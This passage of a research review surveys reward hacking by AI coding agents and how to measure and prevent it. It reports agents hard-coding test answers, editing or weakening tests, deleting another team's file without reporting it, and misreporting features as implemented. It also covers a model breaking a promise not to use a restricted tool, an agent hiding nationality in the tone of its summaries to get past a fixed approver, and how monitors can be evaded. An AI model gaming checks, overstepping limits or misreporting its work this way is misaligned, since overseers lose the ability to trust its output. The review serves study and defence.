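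Nine of the problems are ambiguous because either their tests accept only one of several valid answers or some tests contradict the task. On the other 145, outright hard-coding was rare. Codex with GPT-5 did it once, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 three times and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in *ImpossibleBench*, where agents cheat when the tests block a correct solution.

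GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 44% of the ambiguous problems, compared with about 0% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks when it had tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code an alternative correct answer than a wrong one.

Claude Code also produced "heuristic" solutions on 20.7% of the unambiguous problems. These have some real structure but do not solve the problem in general. For example, a program might try every possibility for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right.

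The researchers compared two ways to detect such behaviour. One flags any program that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out test. The other asks a language model to read the problem and the final code. Held-out tests added little to the model judge, for three reasons:

- They flagged honest mistakes. Of 14 submissions that passed only the visible tests, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.
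- Three heuristic solutions passed every held-out test, because the original test suite covered the problem poorly.
- Some agents hard-coded a few answers and still failed other visible tests, so a search for programs that pass only the visible tests never finds them.

On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged one solution and, as far as the researchers know, missed none. The comparison included only 12 true cases, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Gabor and colleagues expect larger programs to be harder to judge. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and model judges can be unreliable.

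Held-out tests, however, were more useful for withholding reward from hacks than for detecting them. No hard-coded solution to an unambiguous problem passed all the tests. A developer could therefore use them to avoid rewarding hard-coding, but would still reward some of the heuristics.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now old. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and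 that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating goes beyond hard-coding to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

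The difference between GPT-5's 76% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% does not measure a trend, because the tasks are different and most of Gray Swan's can presumably be done honestly. *EvilGenie* compares models on the same tasks, and it found that newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less than older ones. The newer models also solved more of the problems, so Gabor and colleagues cannot rule out that they now hack on harder tasks instead.

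### Applying the two questions

Suppose the altered test expects 6 working days for the week of 2 March. One agent writes a correct function but adds a special case that returns 6 for those dates. Another writes only the correct function and fails the test. Pass/fail scoring gives the first agent 1 and the second 0.

A perfect check of present behaviour would score an honest program above the special case, which gives a wrong answer to the task as written. A longer horizon with the same faulty test would not, because the special case would keep earning its point. The shortcut therefore comes from a misspecified reward. This is a stronger case of misspecification than the original working-days tests, which an honest program could also pass, because this test directly penalises honest work.

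The same reasoning applies to extra records and redefined comparisons, which also immediately make the program wrong. It also applies to the heuristics in *EvilGenie*, although they show how imperfect a held-out test can be.

If an agent corrects a faulty test and writes a correct program, the program would pass even a perfect check of its behaviour. The agent would be penalised only by a check that also covers the instruction to leave the tests alone. If the agent instead weakens a good test, the program may work today, but later programmers lose their warning of a regression, so the harm is delayed. The share of runs with edited tests does not distinguish these cases, so it cannot support a single conclusion about all of them.

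### Nobody rewards the agent during these tests

The researchers tested finished models in all of these experiments, so the score had no effect on the model. Such an evaluation shows a model's disposition, meaning how it already tends to act in a given situation, rather than a current incentive.

Several results show that the agents were not simply trying to raise their score. Stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, although the tests and scoring stayed the same. Given the option to flag a task, GPT-5 used it often enough to bring its cheating down to 9%, even though flagging could not earn a pass. In *EvilGenie*, some agents hard-coded a few answers in programs that still failed other visible tests, so the hard-coding would earn nothing under pass/fail scoring.

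A disposition can still originate in an earlier reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites Anthropic, which attributes Claude Sonnet 3.7's special-casing at least partly to training that rewarded it. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, a developer had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The eight settings included LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test. The further-trained model exploited flaws more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

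This is the best evidence here that training produces the disposition, but it does not separate the effect of the misspecified reward from other causes. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them, so part of the increase comes from greater skill. The researchers also lacked access to the training tasks, so they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

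Zhong and colleagues found another hint that the cheating is habitual. Agents cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks when they had a fuller set of tools, and the researchers suspect that this is because developers mostly train models in set-ups with tools. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended a learned tendency to hack to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

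An agent's immediate situation also affects how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that shared a record of their work. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat were then given a new problem and an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record the first time. No training took place between the two problems, so a measurement of an agent's disposition also reflects the examples it has been shown.

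### Reward seeking

A model trained with a reward that favours hard-coding could learn a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how its work is scored. It could instead learn to work out what the check rewards and do that. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, call the second "reward seeking". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

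Reward seeking is difficult to observe, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. The researchers therefore separated the two by changing what the model believes:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and internal memos, describing a world where the grader rewards one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was either the users or OpenAI's leadership.
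2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy leans towards what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking to that extent.

The second party is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users want the same thing. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model may disbelieve a statement in its prompt, or recognise it as a test. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please.

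They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds it needs the tool to finish. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the earlier version's did.

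The same pattern appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader rose over the run, while preferences between the other parties changed little. Training a model to hack also strengthened the tendency. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points.

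These results make it harder to separate disposition from incentive. A reward-seeking model has a learned disposition to respond to incentives, including ones that don't exist. In *ImpossibleBench*, such a model might hard-code answers because the visible tests seem likely to determine its score, even though no score is being used to train it. A model with a narrow habit of hard-coding would produce the same code. Zhong and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations, because stricter wording could interrupt a habit or change the model's prediction of what the grader will reward.

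### Stopping when a guessed-at check passes

Agents can also try to satisfy a check they only imagine, without exploiting any flaw in a real one. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that guess which tests the evaluation will run, write a few easy ones of their own and declare the task finished as soon as these pass. They miss unusual cases and fail to meet the real requirement. Fu attributes this to reward seeking but does not call it reward hacking, because the agent neither tampers with a test nor hard-codes an answer. The evidence that reward seeking is the cause comes from one engineer's experience of training agents, but a controlled experiment shows similar behaviour.

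In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two commercial agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library in a different programming framework. The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour. In six runs, the agents could not use these tests and had to decide for themselves when they were done. They delivered real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the tests. The agents' own tests did not exercise the interactive features. One agent considered testing the table in a browser but decided against it because its existing tests "cover the logic".

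Like hard-coding, early stopping is better explained by a misspecified reward than by a short horizon. A perfect check would penalise the missing features immediately. If later tasks also counted but the check stayed as shallow as the agent's own tests, stopping early would still score well and save effort each time. As with the other evaluations, this only describes a kind of score that could have led agents to learn the behaviour, because Ma and colleagues did not examine how their agents were trained.

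### Would a better check remove the habit?

In Ma and colleagues' other twelve runs, the agents had a much better check. They could run the 222 tests while they worked and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code. The tests were accurate, and a correct library would pass them all. A table's behaviour is visible only when a page displays it, so the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

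In the eleven runs where the agent built such a page, it passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of them, at least one major feature, such as sorting or selecting rows, worked only because the agent had written it into the demonstration page. The library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the unused library code, the tests still passed. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and reported that it had implemented the table's sorting, selection and resizing.

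The better check fixed the missing features, but the agents could still neglect whatever it did not cover. A perfect check would have caught this, since the task explicitly asked for a reusable library. With only 18 runs and two agents, the experiment cannot establish how common the behaviour is, but it does show that fixing one gap in a check need not change the agents' tendency to work towards the check.

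The agents in that experiment were finished models, but a developer can also continue training under the better check. A narrow habit should then fade wherever the training tasks trigger it, because it is no longer rewarded. Reward seeking is harder to train away. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts a perfect check will do good work and receive full reward, and Højmark and colleagues point out that training then has no way to penalise the underlying strategy. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that training against misbehaviour may only update the model's beliefs about what is rewarded. The model could then go back to hard-coding under a weaker check.

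A perfect check would not reward hard-coding, but a model that had already learned to hard-code might still do it. A model trained with a perfect check from the start would have had no reason to learn it. Repairing the checks during training, before the habit is established, is therefore a different intervention from correcting a model afterwards.

A low cheating rate does not show which kind of correction a developer has achieved. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% means that it seldom cheats on tasks like Gray Swan's, which is valuable to users whatever the reason. But a model could score that well either because it does the task for its own sake or because it expects the grader to catch cheating. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognise a test of reward seeking, and that GPT-5.5 chose the style users preferred after treating the conflict between grader and users as a test.

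Their method could be used for a more direct experiment. After training a model under a repaired check, researchers could teach one copy that graders reward passing even a faulty test while users want the program to follow the specification, teach a second copy the reverse, and then give both the tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. If only the first copy hard-coded answers, the repair would have changed what the model expected to be rewarded for, but the model would still be seeking reward.

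## Repairing the checks during training

Evaluations such as *ImpossibleBench* test models after training, so they cannot show whether a better reward would have prevented the shortcuts. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team changed the reward during training by removing tasks with bad tests and penalising agents for looking up existing solutions. Every episode still ended at submission, so the study improved the checks without changing the horizon.

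### False positives and false negatives

A test suite gives a false positive when it passes a wrong solution, and a false negative when it fails a correct one. The two date tests for the working-days function give a false positive when they pass the lookup table. A test that wrongly expected 6 days would give a false negative by failing a correct function. Training on these results reinforces bad work in the first case and penalises good work in the second.

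Qwen's pipeline turns merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) into tasks. It runs each test script only on the old code and the repaired code, so the tests may still pass wrong solutions or fail correct ones. One task's whole instruction was "do-while loop", but its tests also required a bitwise operator. Another task was about a package that failed to load without an optional library, but its tests checked unrelated plasma physics calculations.

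Public datasets have the same problems. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The paper also examines solutions that passed their tests and were then used to train an open coding agent. Of 873 that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer from it on a case that the task described. Many of these differences were harmless, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these wrong fixes checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table, so the agent's training data included rewarded hard-coding.

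### Filtering out mismatched tasks

The Qwen Team built a language model judge to find bad tasks before training. The judge can run commands in the task's repository and read its tests. It checks whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match the instruction.

The researchers compared the judge with human labels using the F1 score, a measure out of 100 that counts both false alarms and missed cases. The judge scored 94 on clarity but only 75 on whether the tests matched. Giving the judge worked examples and the human fix raised its matching score to 81 but lowered its clarity score to 91. Matching is harder because the judge has to infer from the source code what the tests exercise.

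Training on the filtered tasks improved a Qwen-Turbo model's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that the model never solved included many more bad ones than tasks it usually solved, so some tasks that seemed hard were just broken. The filter removes both tasks whose tests are too strict and tasks whose tests are too lenient, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two errors.

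### What agents did to pass

Even well-matched tests examine only the final code. An agent that finds the original fix and copies it will pass them. The team had already deleted later commits from each repository's history and blocked internet access where a task did not need it. They then used an automated review to label seven suspicious behaviours in Qwen-Turbo's training runs:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed the tests |
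|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix outside the repository | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

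The label "fitting to visible tests" covers hard-coding, such as a branch for a particular sample input, and other ways of tailoring code to those tests. In one example, the agent wrote a special branch for date calculations because of the settings the visible tests used.

The researchers infer that their earlier clean-up had reduced the advantage of several known leaks, but that actively looking for a solution still helped. The figures are weak evidence that the leaks became less useful, because agents may resort to shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, where they would usually fail anyway. For example, honest runs might pass 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and a shortcut might raise these rates to 95% and 45%. If 80% of shortcut runs but only 40% of honest runs are on hard tasks, the shortcut runs pass 55% of the time overall and the honest runs 66%, so the shortcut looks harmful even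 though it helps on both easy and hard tasks.

The overall rates cannot show whether a shortcut scores higher than other attempts at the same task, which is the comparison training commonly makes. The correlations are also small, from −0.113 to +0.054 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The table shows how often runs with each behaviour passed the tests. Fitting to visible tests appeared in 30% of runs and passed 51.6% of the time, so about 15% of all runs did this and passed. About 3% of all runs retrieved a solution and passed. Fitting to the tests accounted for about five times as many passing runs, despite its lower success rate. Some of that code may have been sound, since the review labelled how the agent worked and did not measure whether its program was correct.

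### Penalising the route to a solution

The team next added a monitor to the training of another version of Qwen-Turbo. It checked each run's commands, network requests, file edits and final patch for signs of known tricks, such as searching for the original pull request. A match reduced the run's reward. Periodically, a reviewing agent read recent runs, especially those that had passed or had triggered the monitor, and new tricks that recurred were added to the monitor's list.

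The researchers compared this model with one trained without the monitor. They called a passing solution "hacked" if its run triggered the monitor and "clean" if it did not:

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
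| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The ordinary test score counts both clean and hacked solutions. It averaged 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the worse model. Late in the run without the monitor, clean solutions declined sharply even while the test pass rate could stay high.

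This experiment is stronger evidence for the reward explanation than any evaluation of a finished model, because the researchers changed the reward while keeping the horizon short, and the model behaved differently. However, they used the same monitor to penalise runs in training and to label runs "clean" in the results, so a model that learned to copy in ways the monitor missed would also look clean. Regular updates make the monitor harder to evade, but an independent review of the final runs would have been a better test.

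The result also concerns copying more than hard-coding. Most of the patterns the researchers describe for the monitor are ways of finding an existing fix, and the researchers do not report how often the trained model still fitted its code to visible tests.

A copied fix can be correct and as easy to maintain as the original, because the code is the same. It would therefore pass even a perfect check of the program's behaviour, and a reward measured over a longer horizon would not penalise it either. Copying is harmful because the agent learns to search for answers that will not exist when a user brings it a new problem. The reward is misspecified only if the task includes a rule about how to solve it, which is the kind of rule the monitor enforces.

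### One regression and the reward is zero

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, with tests it could not see. Experts at Surge AI, a data company, wrote 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to change a real repository. Hidden tests checked the requested change, and other tests checked that existing features still worked. The other 700 tasks asked for a result in a command-line environment, and hidden checks examined that result.

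The reward for a repository task is:

R = G × (requested checks passed ÷ all requested checks)

G is 1 if every test of existing behaviour passes and 0 if any fails. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing gets 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets 0.

Partial credit helps because the training method learns from differences between eight attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing everything, then under pass/fail scoring all eight will get the same score 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. But partial credit alone would let an agent gain by adding new features at the expense of old ones. The rule about regressions prevents this trade. (An ordinary pass/fail reward that includes the old tests prevents it too.)

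The share of tests passed is still a rough measure of progress. *CodeLift* (2026) points out that one feature may have a single difficult test and another a hundred trivial ones. In one of Mehta and colleagues' evaluation tasks, an agent that put two functions in the wrong place missed one of 20 requirements and failed 16 of 137 tests.

After training, the model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add new features to existing repositories. It also completed five of the 20 very long tasks in SWE-Marathon, up from one. Each result comes from a single run, and the 95% confidence intervals for these three gains all include zero, but the pooled improvement is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

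The study has no comparison model trained without the regression rule or with visible tests, so nobody can tell how much the rule or hiding the tests contributed. Regressions were probably a minor part of the original model's trouble on DeepSWE, since 84% of its failed runs broke no existing tests. The typical failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. However, in the pairs of runs the researchers read, the trained model took more care with old features. For example, when both models were asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, the original model deleted two components it was supposed to preserve, and the trained model kept them.

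### Which deferred costs the rule covers

A regression often causes trouble after the episode, when a customer uses the broken feature or the next programmer inherits a failing test. The rule penalizes the agent for the regression immediately. This could matter a great deal in practice, because Pan and colleagues traced most of the extra difficulty of later maintenance to such inherited failures. But the program is already wrong when the agent submits it, so a perfect check of present behaviour would also catch the regression. The rule works by checking more of the present program, without lengthening the horizon.

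Problems that leave every existing test passing still fall outside the episode. An agent that adds a fifth copy of the tax calculation breaks nothing and gets full reward. The rule may even encourage duplication, because merging the copies means editing four functions that already work, and a single broken test would lose the agent the whole reward. If merging had a 5% chance of breaking a test, the agent would lose 5% of its expected reward and gain nothing.

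### Does every fixed check eventually fail?

The Qwen Team argue that training widens the gap between a check and the user's intent. They conclude that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve, and that developers must keep changing their checks. In their work on web pages, for example, when a judge scored only the source code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser did not have this problem.

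They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide every question about what programs do. This rules out a perfect automatic check for all programs, but it doesn't show that a particular model will find the gaps in a particular check.

Rajan's audit tests the claim more directly. He asked two models to write wrong patches that would pass the existing tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded for 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Both could see part of the correct fix, and without it the newer model's rate was 32.0%. A passing patch counted as wrong if it behaved at all differently from the reference fix, so the successes could include some valid alternatives. Still, the number of usable gaps clearly depended on which model was searching for them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar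 search in Xiaomi's training environments, where an agent assigned to find exploits uncovered many that the existing clean-up had missed.

However, optimising against a leaky check need not widen the gap between reward and correctness, at least for small models on short tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks, rewarding one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with stricter ones (about 105). The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the two copies finished only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. The share of wrong programs that the weak tests rewarded did not grow over 400 training steps, and untrained models already made the same errors.

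Stronger models do not always exploit more, either. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate exploitation in passing runs on SWE-bench Pro. The share of passed tasks with a confirmed case rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Access to the internet and to repository histories varied between the groups, so the figures are only descriptive, but they contradict a simple rule that more capable models cheat more.

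The evidence supports a narrower claim than Qwen's. A check that was adequate for one model may have gaps that the next can find, so developers have to re-examine it. Whether the next model exploits them also depends on its training. Nobody has yet compared a good fixed check with a regularly updated one over several generations of models, and the Qwen Team did not compare their monitor with a version left unchanged from the start.

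Changing a check can also make it worse. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the decisive tests that a model wrote to block exploits failed on the correct fix, so adding them without review would have created false negatives. When the Qwen Team refined the instructions for an agent that evaluates whole programs, the rate at which it picked the best of several programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a still more detailed version of the instructions lowered it to 59.6%. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route to a leaked solution could leave another open, so after each repair they gave agents fresh attempts and checked that honest solutions still passed.

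### Is the code any easier to change?

Qwen's study and Mehta and colleagues' study both counted solved tasks and did not measure how well later changes to the code succeed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* found that this can differ between two solutions that pass the same tests.

The work that comes closest to rewarding maintainability is from Xiaomi. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to compare all the attempts at a task and rank the ones that passed. The model scored the approach, precision, size of the change, side effects and consistency with the existing code. Higher-ranked solutions then received a larger share of the credit, while the total credit for passing solutions stayed about the same.

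After 28 training steps, the model trained this way solved 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks, compared with 50.2% for one trained on pass/fail rewards. Its code also scored higher for quality on a sample of 30 tasks, at 4.03 against 3.70. A different model, Claude Opus 5, gave these scores using the same five criteria that training had rewarded. The higher quality score therefore shows that the trained model learned to meet those criteria, but its code may not be easier to change.

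The tax example shows how the criteria could conflict. They favour reusing existing code, which counts against adding a fifth copy. They also penalise unrelated refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and a grader could easily count merging the other four copies as unrelated. Which patch is better depends on whether the tax rules will change, which the grader has to guess.

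*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, looked at reward models that score readability and maintainability. It found no well-documented study that had trained a coding model on such a reward and then measured those qualities with independent instruments. The review also describes a model that learned to produce empty code or comments when it was rewarded for quality alone.

Researchers could directly test whether repairing the check also makes programs easier to change later. They could train two copies of a model, one with the repaired check and one without, and have both solve the same tasks. They would keep only the solutions that passed a thorough set of hidden tests, then ask a third agent to make the same changes to each program. If the repair helped, the third agent would succeed more often, or with less work, on the programs from the copy trained with the repaired check.

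## Training over two steps with the same checks

The Qwen Team improved the checks and kept the horizon short. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did roughly the opposite in their January 2025 paper on MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They trained a model to write tests and then a program, using the same imperfect checks throughout. Some training runs maximised the total score over both steps, while others maximised each step's score separately. With the longer horizon, the model learned a way of cheating that it did not learn with the shorter one.

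### A model that writes its own tests

In the first step of each episode, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short Python problem, such as deciding whether a triangle has two equal sides, and wrote ten tests for it. In the second step, it received the problem again, along with its own tests, and wrote a program.

A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did not change during training, judged the tests. Each test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected answer was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The judge averaged the points and ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, so ten copies of one easy test could earn full marks. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score.

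The researchers also had ten to twenty reliable tests for each problem, which they used only to measure how good the programs really were. The experiment represents work that an overseer can only partly assess, where the agent helps to define what counts as success. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because Gemini had already had so much training on similar problems that it would otherwise have had little left to learn. Farquhar and colleagues believe this prompt subtly affected the training. They report that without the prompt, ordinary training still leads to cheating, but the MONA version learns nothing new.

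### The two objectives

Let sᵢ be what the model sees at step i, aᵢ what it writes in reply, and r(sᵢ, aᵢ) the score for that reply. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours replies that maximise the current score plus the expected scores of all later steps:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is the discount factor. MONA leaves out the later steps and maximises only:

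rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the reply will help later. The researchers did not separate the two in the test-writing experiment. They regarded the judge's score for the tests as a kind of approval, because tests contribute only indirectly to the final goal of a correct program.

If T is the judge's score for the tests and C is the program's score, the two methods maximise the following:

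| Method | While writing the tests | While writing the program |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1T + γC | C |
| MONA | 0.1T | C |

The methods differ only in the term γC. Ordinary training also credits the model's choice of tests for how well the later program scores on them.

### Sorting without sorting

After 300 to 400 training updates, both versions of the model wrote programs with fewer obvious mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. The model with ordinary training tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing just a space.

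After about 500 updates, the model with ordinary training was cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program then returned the list unchanged:

```python
# The same test, ten times over:
assert test_function([1, 2, 3, 4, 5]) == [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]

def test_function(A):
    return A
```

The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the other model settled on an even simpler strategy of repeating one test ten times and returning a constant.

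The model with ordinary training looked like the better programmer when judged by its own tests, but the MONA model did much better on the reliable tests. The paper plots both scores as curves and doesn't give the numbers. Both models tried this kind of cheating during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

This is multi-step reward hacking because the hack needs both steps to work. A program that returns the list unchanged would fail a varied set of tests, and trivial tests earn the agent no extra reward until it writes a program that exploits them. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself.

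### How the longer horizon changed the incentive

Ten varied tests and ten copies of a trivial one can both earn full marks from the judge, so a model that maximises only 0.1T gains little by choosing one over the other. Easy tests may have a slight advantage because they are easier to get right, and one wrong answer among ten valid tests lowers the judge's score from 1 to 0.93. The MONA model kept writing varied tests even though it made mistakes in its longer sentences.

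Ordinary training breaks the tie in favour of the trivial tests. Even an agent that always sorts correctly gains slightly from them, because returning a list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which is worth 0.016. An agent that makes mistakes gains much more. If its programs pass six out of ten varied tests on average, switching to trivial tests can raise C by 0.4.

A better judge might not have been enough to prevent this. Because T has a weight of only 0.1, the agent would lose 0.1 if the judge gave trivial tests no points, which is less than the 0.4 it gains (ignoring the discount). The same judge would work well under MONA, where the program's score cannot make up for the loss. Under ordinary training, the developer would also have to give the tests more weight or score the program with reliable tests.

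The answers to the perfect-check and longer-horizon questions show that a misspecified reward caused the trivial tests, even though the longer horizon set off the cheating. The tests are already bad when the model submits them, so a perfect check of the first step alone would remove the failure. Counting the second step with the same checks makes the failure worse.

The agent in the MONA experiment writes the later check itself, whereas the hard-coded program in the earlier worked example faced fixed tests. A longer horizon therefore also gives the agent a reason to weaken that check.

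### Approval in advance

Under MONA, the overseer must approve an action before anyone sees its result. The approval could be a person's rating, a hand-written rule or a learned judge. It doesn't have to be immediate, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest it could even involve a whole research project.

This method could in principle help with problems that appear later. When an agent adds refunds to the shop's software, an overseer could approve of merging the four existing tax calculations because tax rates are likely to change. The agent would earn the approval in the same episode, before any rate changed. As with the shaping argument, how well this works depends on how accurate the overseer's forecast is. Farquhar and colleagues did not test the method on maintainability.

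The cheating can come back if approval depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the overseer asked a fixed copy of the model to write a program for each set of tests, and approved the tests if the program passed them. The agent would again have a reason to write ten copies of a sorted list, because almost any program would pass those tests and earn them high approval. The researchers saw this effect in another environment, where the agent had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. When approval depended on the decisions of a fixed model, the agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries.

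Forecasts can cause the same problem if they predict the measured reward instead of the real benefit. If an overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might spot a trick and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why. In the safest kind of approval that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer judges whether an action would help the overseer finish the task personally. At the other extreme, the overseer plays out the whole task and uses the final reward as the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

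### What MONA cannot prevent

MONA does not stop single-step reward hacking. In the second step of the test-writing experiment, the model could still hard-code the expected answers, and training with MONA would reward it when the program passed. Farquhar and colleagues expect developers to catch such cheating by other means, but each step must be small enough to judge accurately. Judging so many small steps could take a lot of work when a coding agent makes hundreds of tool calls. If the developer instead treats the whole patch as one step, MONA does not protect against anything the agent does before submitting it.

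The method may also make agents less capable, because an overseer can only approve of plans that seem useful in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Similarly, an agent that found an unusual but excellent program design might receive no credit for it.

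The loss in capability is limited, at least in theory. The researchers prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert could expect from that point on, a model that perfectly maximises the MONA objective does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it chooses the best next action, judged by the expert's prospects, instead of copying what the expert would do.

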